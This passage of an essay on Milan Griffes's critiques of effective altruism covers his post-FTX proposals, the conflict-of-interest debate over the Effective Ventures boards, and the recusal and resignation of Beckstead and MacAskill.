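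Leech also tried to explain why Griffes had made so little impression, even though he had more first-hand experience of EA's central organisations than most critics. He conjectured that the main reason was style, and that "inferential distance", the number of background steps a reader would need to follow the argument, plausibly mattered too. The 2019 thread offers some support on style. Melchin said it was not the first time Griffes's writing had jarred on her, and Gaensbauer complained that he asked questions to avoid stating inconvenient opinions. Griffes replied that he didn't yet know enough to recommend a structure and wanted to think in public, which Gaensbauer accepted. Inferential distance makes the 2022 list hard to follow, because it condenses 22 disputes into a line or two each and often refers to a friend's work by Twitter handle alone.

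### After the collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's best-known donors, and people had expected the FTX Foundation to become one of its largest funders. FTX had supplied the second large source of money that Griffes wanted in 2019, but less of the variety among decision-makers that he had also asked for. Nick Beckstead, who was on the team of FTX's Future Fund, and MacAskill, who advised it, were both trustees of Effective Ventures.

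Asked what EA organisations and leaders should do in the next few months, Griffes proposed that they pause new grant investigations, pause public outreach and other attempts to grow the movement, and hold something close to a formal truth and reconciliation process. He also wanted more "inner work", such as therapy, meditation and time in nature. Readers who disagreed didn't persuade him. He asked them to explain why they disagreed, saying he held the recommendations with high conviction but was open to changing his mind.

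A pause would clearly hurt the many projects that had just lost money they were counting on from FTX and needed other funders. The case for some kind of reconciliation is stronger. In December 2022, 31% of respondents to Rethink Priorities' *FTX community response survey results* said they had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders outside FTX and its sister company Alameda, while most said they had not.

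Griffes also criticized the movement's leaders for noticing so little. He endorsed a point by the economist Tyler Cowen that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had foreseen the danger to the fund itself, which gave Cowen less confidence in their ability to predict existential risks. Other commenters objected that professional investors such as Sequoia Capital had missed the problem too, with far more money at stake. Griffes thought those firms were a poor benchmark because they had been investing in an overheated market. He blamed the "elite EAs" who, in his words, had mentored Bankman-Fried and incubated FTX, because they had the best opportunity to learn what was going on. He did not blame ordinary members or grant recipients, and he added that he did not know "who knew what when". When one of his opponents, Lukas Gloor, called part of his argument snarky, Griffes answered that snark did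 not make a comment worse.

### Rivals to the central organisations

The collapse made forum members look harder at Effective Ventures, which ran the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, EA Funds and several other projects under the same British and American boards. In December 2022 a forum member posting as ludwigbald argued in *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and that the group should break up. He pointed out, for example, that EA's introductory website linked to 80,000 Hours but not to Probably Good, a competing careers service. He had to correct several mistakes, including missing the page where Giving What We Can disclosed its conflicts of interest.

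Griffes pointed to another conflict of interest. Claire Zabel was both a trustee of Effective Ventures and a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, which funded CEA. A commenter replied that major funders often sit on the boards of charities they support. The head of Giving What We Can reported that in two and a half years the trustees had never influenced its strategy. He thought a better criticism was that a few busy trustees had too little time for each project. His account is first-hand evidence against the idea that the boards controlled everything, although he answered to them.

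The thread then turned to whether anyone could start a rival. One commenter was sure that nobody would try to stop a new organisation with goals similar to CEA's. Griffes agreed that nobody would sue, but expected four kinds of resistance:

- People would discourage the founders in private.
- Existing groups would exclude them from coordination channels, such as EA's Slack groups.
- Others would write publicly that the project should join the existing movement.
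- EA professionals would try to limit its money from the usual funders.

Losing access to funding would hurt most, because so much of the money came from Open Philanthropy. But Griffes named no organisation that had been treated this way, and ludwigbald offered Probably Good as a counterexample. He wrote that it had the community's support, though less than 80,000 Hours had. He still expected a competitor to CEA to get less help than Effective Ventures did.

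Griffes accepted Probably Good as "a reasonable counterexample to my model". He added that it was not really a direct competitor, since it served a different audience and had consulted 80,000 Hours on how to set itself up. He was also interested to see how its relations with 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy would fare as funding shrank. Excluding projects that are not direct competitors is fair, but it makes his prediction less interesting, because one would expect a project that set out to replace an existing organisation to meet resistance in any field.

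### Recusal or leave of absence

In early 2023 Beckstead and MacAskill were still trustees of Effective Ventures but had recused themselves from everything related to FTX. Beckstead sat on both its British and American boards, and MacAskill only on the British one. Commenters on *Should EVF consider appointing new board members?* disagreed about whether recusal was enough. One thought a conventional board would at least have put both men on leave, which would not imply misconduct. Another felt uneasy about penalising people without concrete evidence of wrongdoing. Someone also pointed out that the British board had only five members and could hardly spare two during a crisis.

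Nicole Ross, a trustee of the American board, wrote that the two boards had commissioned an independent investigation by the law firm Mintz and would wait for its results before deciding whether to remove anyone over FTX. Griffes thanked her and asked why Beckstead had been recused instead of placed on leave. He then asked Zabel the same question about both men. The reply was that, as far as the board understood when it explored its options, "one can't place a trustee on a leave of absence", because leave would conflict with a trustee's duties to the organisation.

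This puzzled Griffes, who had thought that the purpose of leave was to relieve trustees of their duties during an investigation. He stressed that he was not trying to antagonise anyone. He wanted to understand how the leaders made decisions because he thought past secrecy had contributed to bad outcomes.

British governance guidance supports the board on the legal point. According to the Chartered Governance Institute, trustees on extended leave remain in office with all their statutory duties until they resign or are formally removed. Informal labels such as "non-participating" have no legal effect. So leave would not have done what Griffes wanted, at least in Britain. The guidance doesn't rule out trustees stepping back in practice, and charities evidently let them, though they risk remaining responsible for decisions they had no part in.

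Beckstead left both boards on 23 August 2023. Rose and lincolnq (2023) explained in *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* that his recusal had made it difficult for him to contribute enough to be worth staying. MacAskill stepped down as a trustee of EV UK on 21 September. According to lincolnq (2023), in *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*, he had for several months intended to leave but had planned to wait for replacements, and he was still recused from a significant part of the board's business. Griffes had been right to question the recusals, though both trustees eventually resigned rather than taking the leave he had asked about.

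### Writing and projects since 2023

Griffes's public work since then consists largely of short comments. His forum profile lists his job at Lionheart Ventures but no independent project. He has kept up several older interests. In 2023 he shared a new paper on jhana meditation from a Harvard research centre, a year after proposing jhana as a cause. He also asked the researcher Bob Fischer whether an analysis of animals had covered cows, since a slaughtered cow yields about four times as much meat as a pig. Fischer said it had not, but that the numbers would be comparable to those for pigs and he needed to extend the work.

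In other comments, Griffes returned to his criticisms of the movement. He cited an interview with the investor Peter Thiel to support his claim that the Long Reflection would probably be totalitarian. When the forum published its usage figures, he asked whether FTX explained the surge in monthly users in 2022. A commenter attributed the surge to publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, followed by the FTX scandal, and noted that numbers had since fallen steadily for more than two years. More recently, Griffes assured a reader that a lottery "isn't fictional" and that "we're executing on the plan as stated", but he did not say in that comment what the plan was or who was working on it with him.
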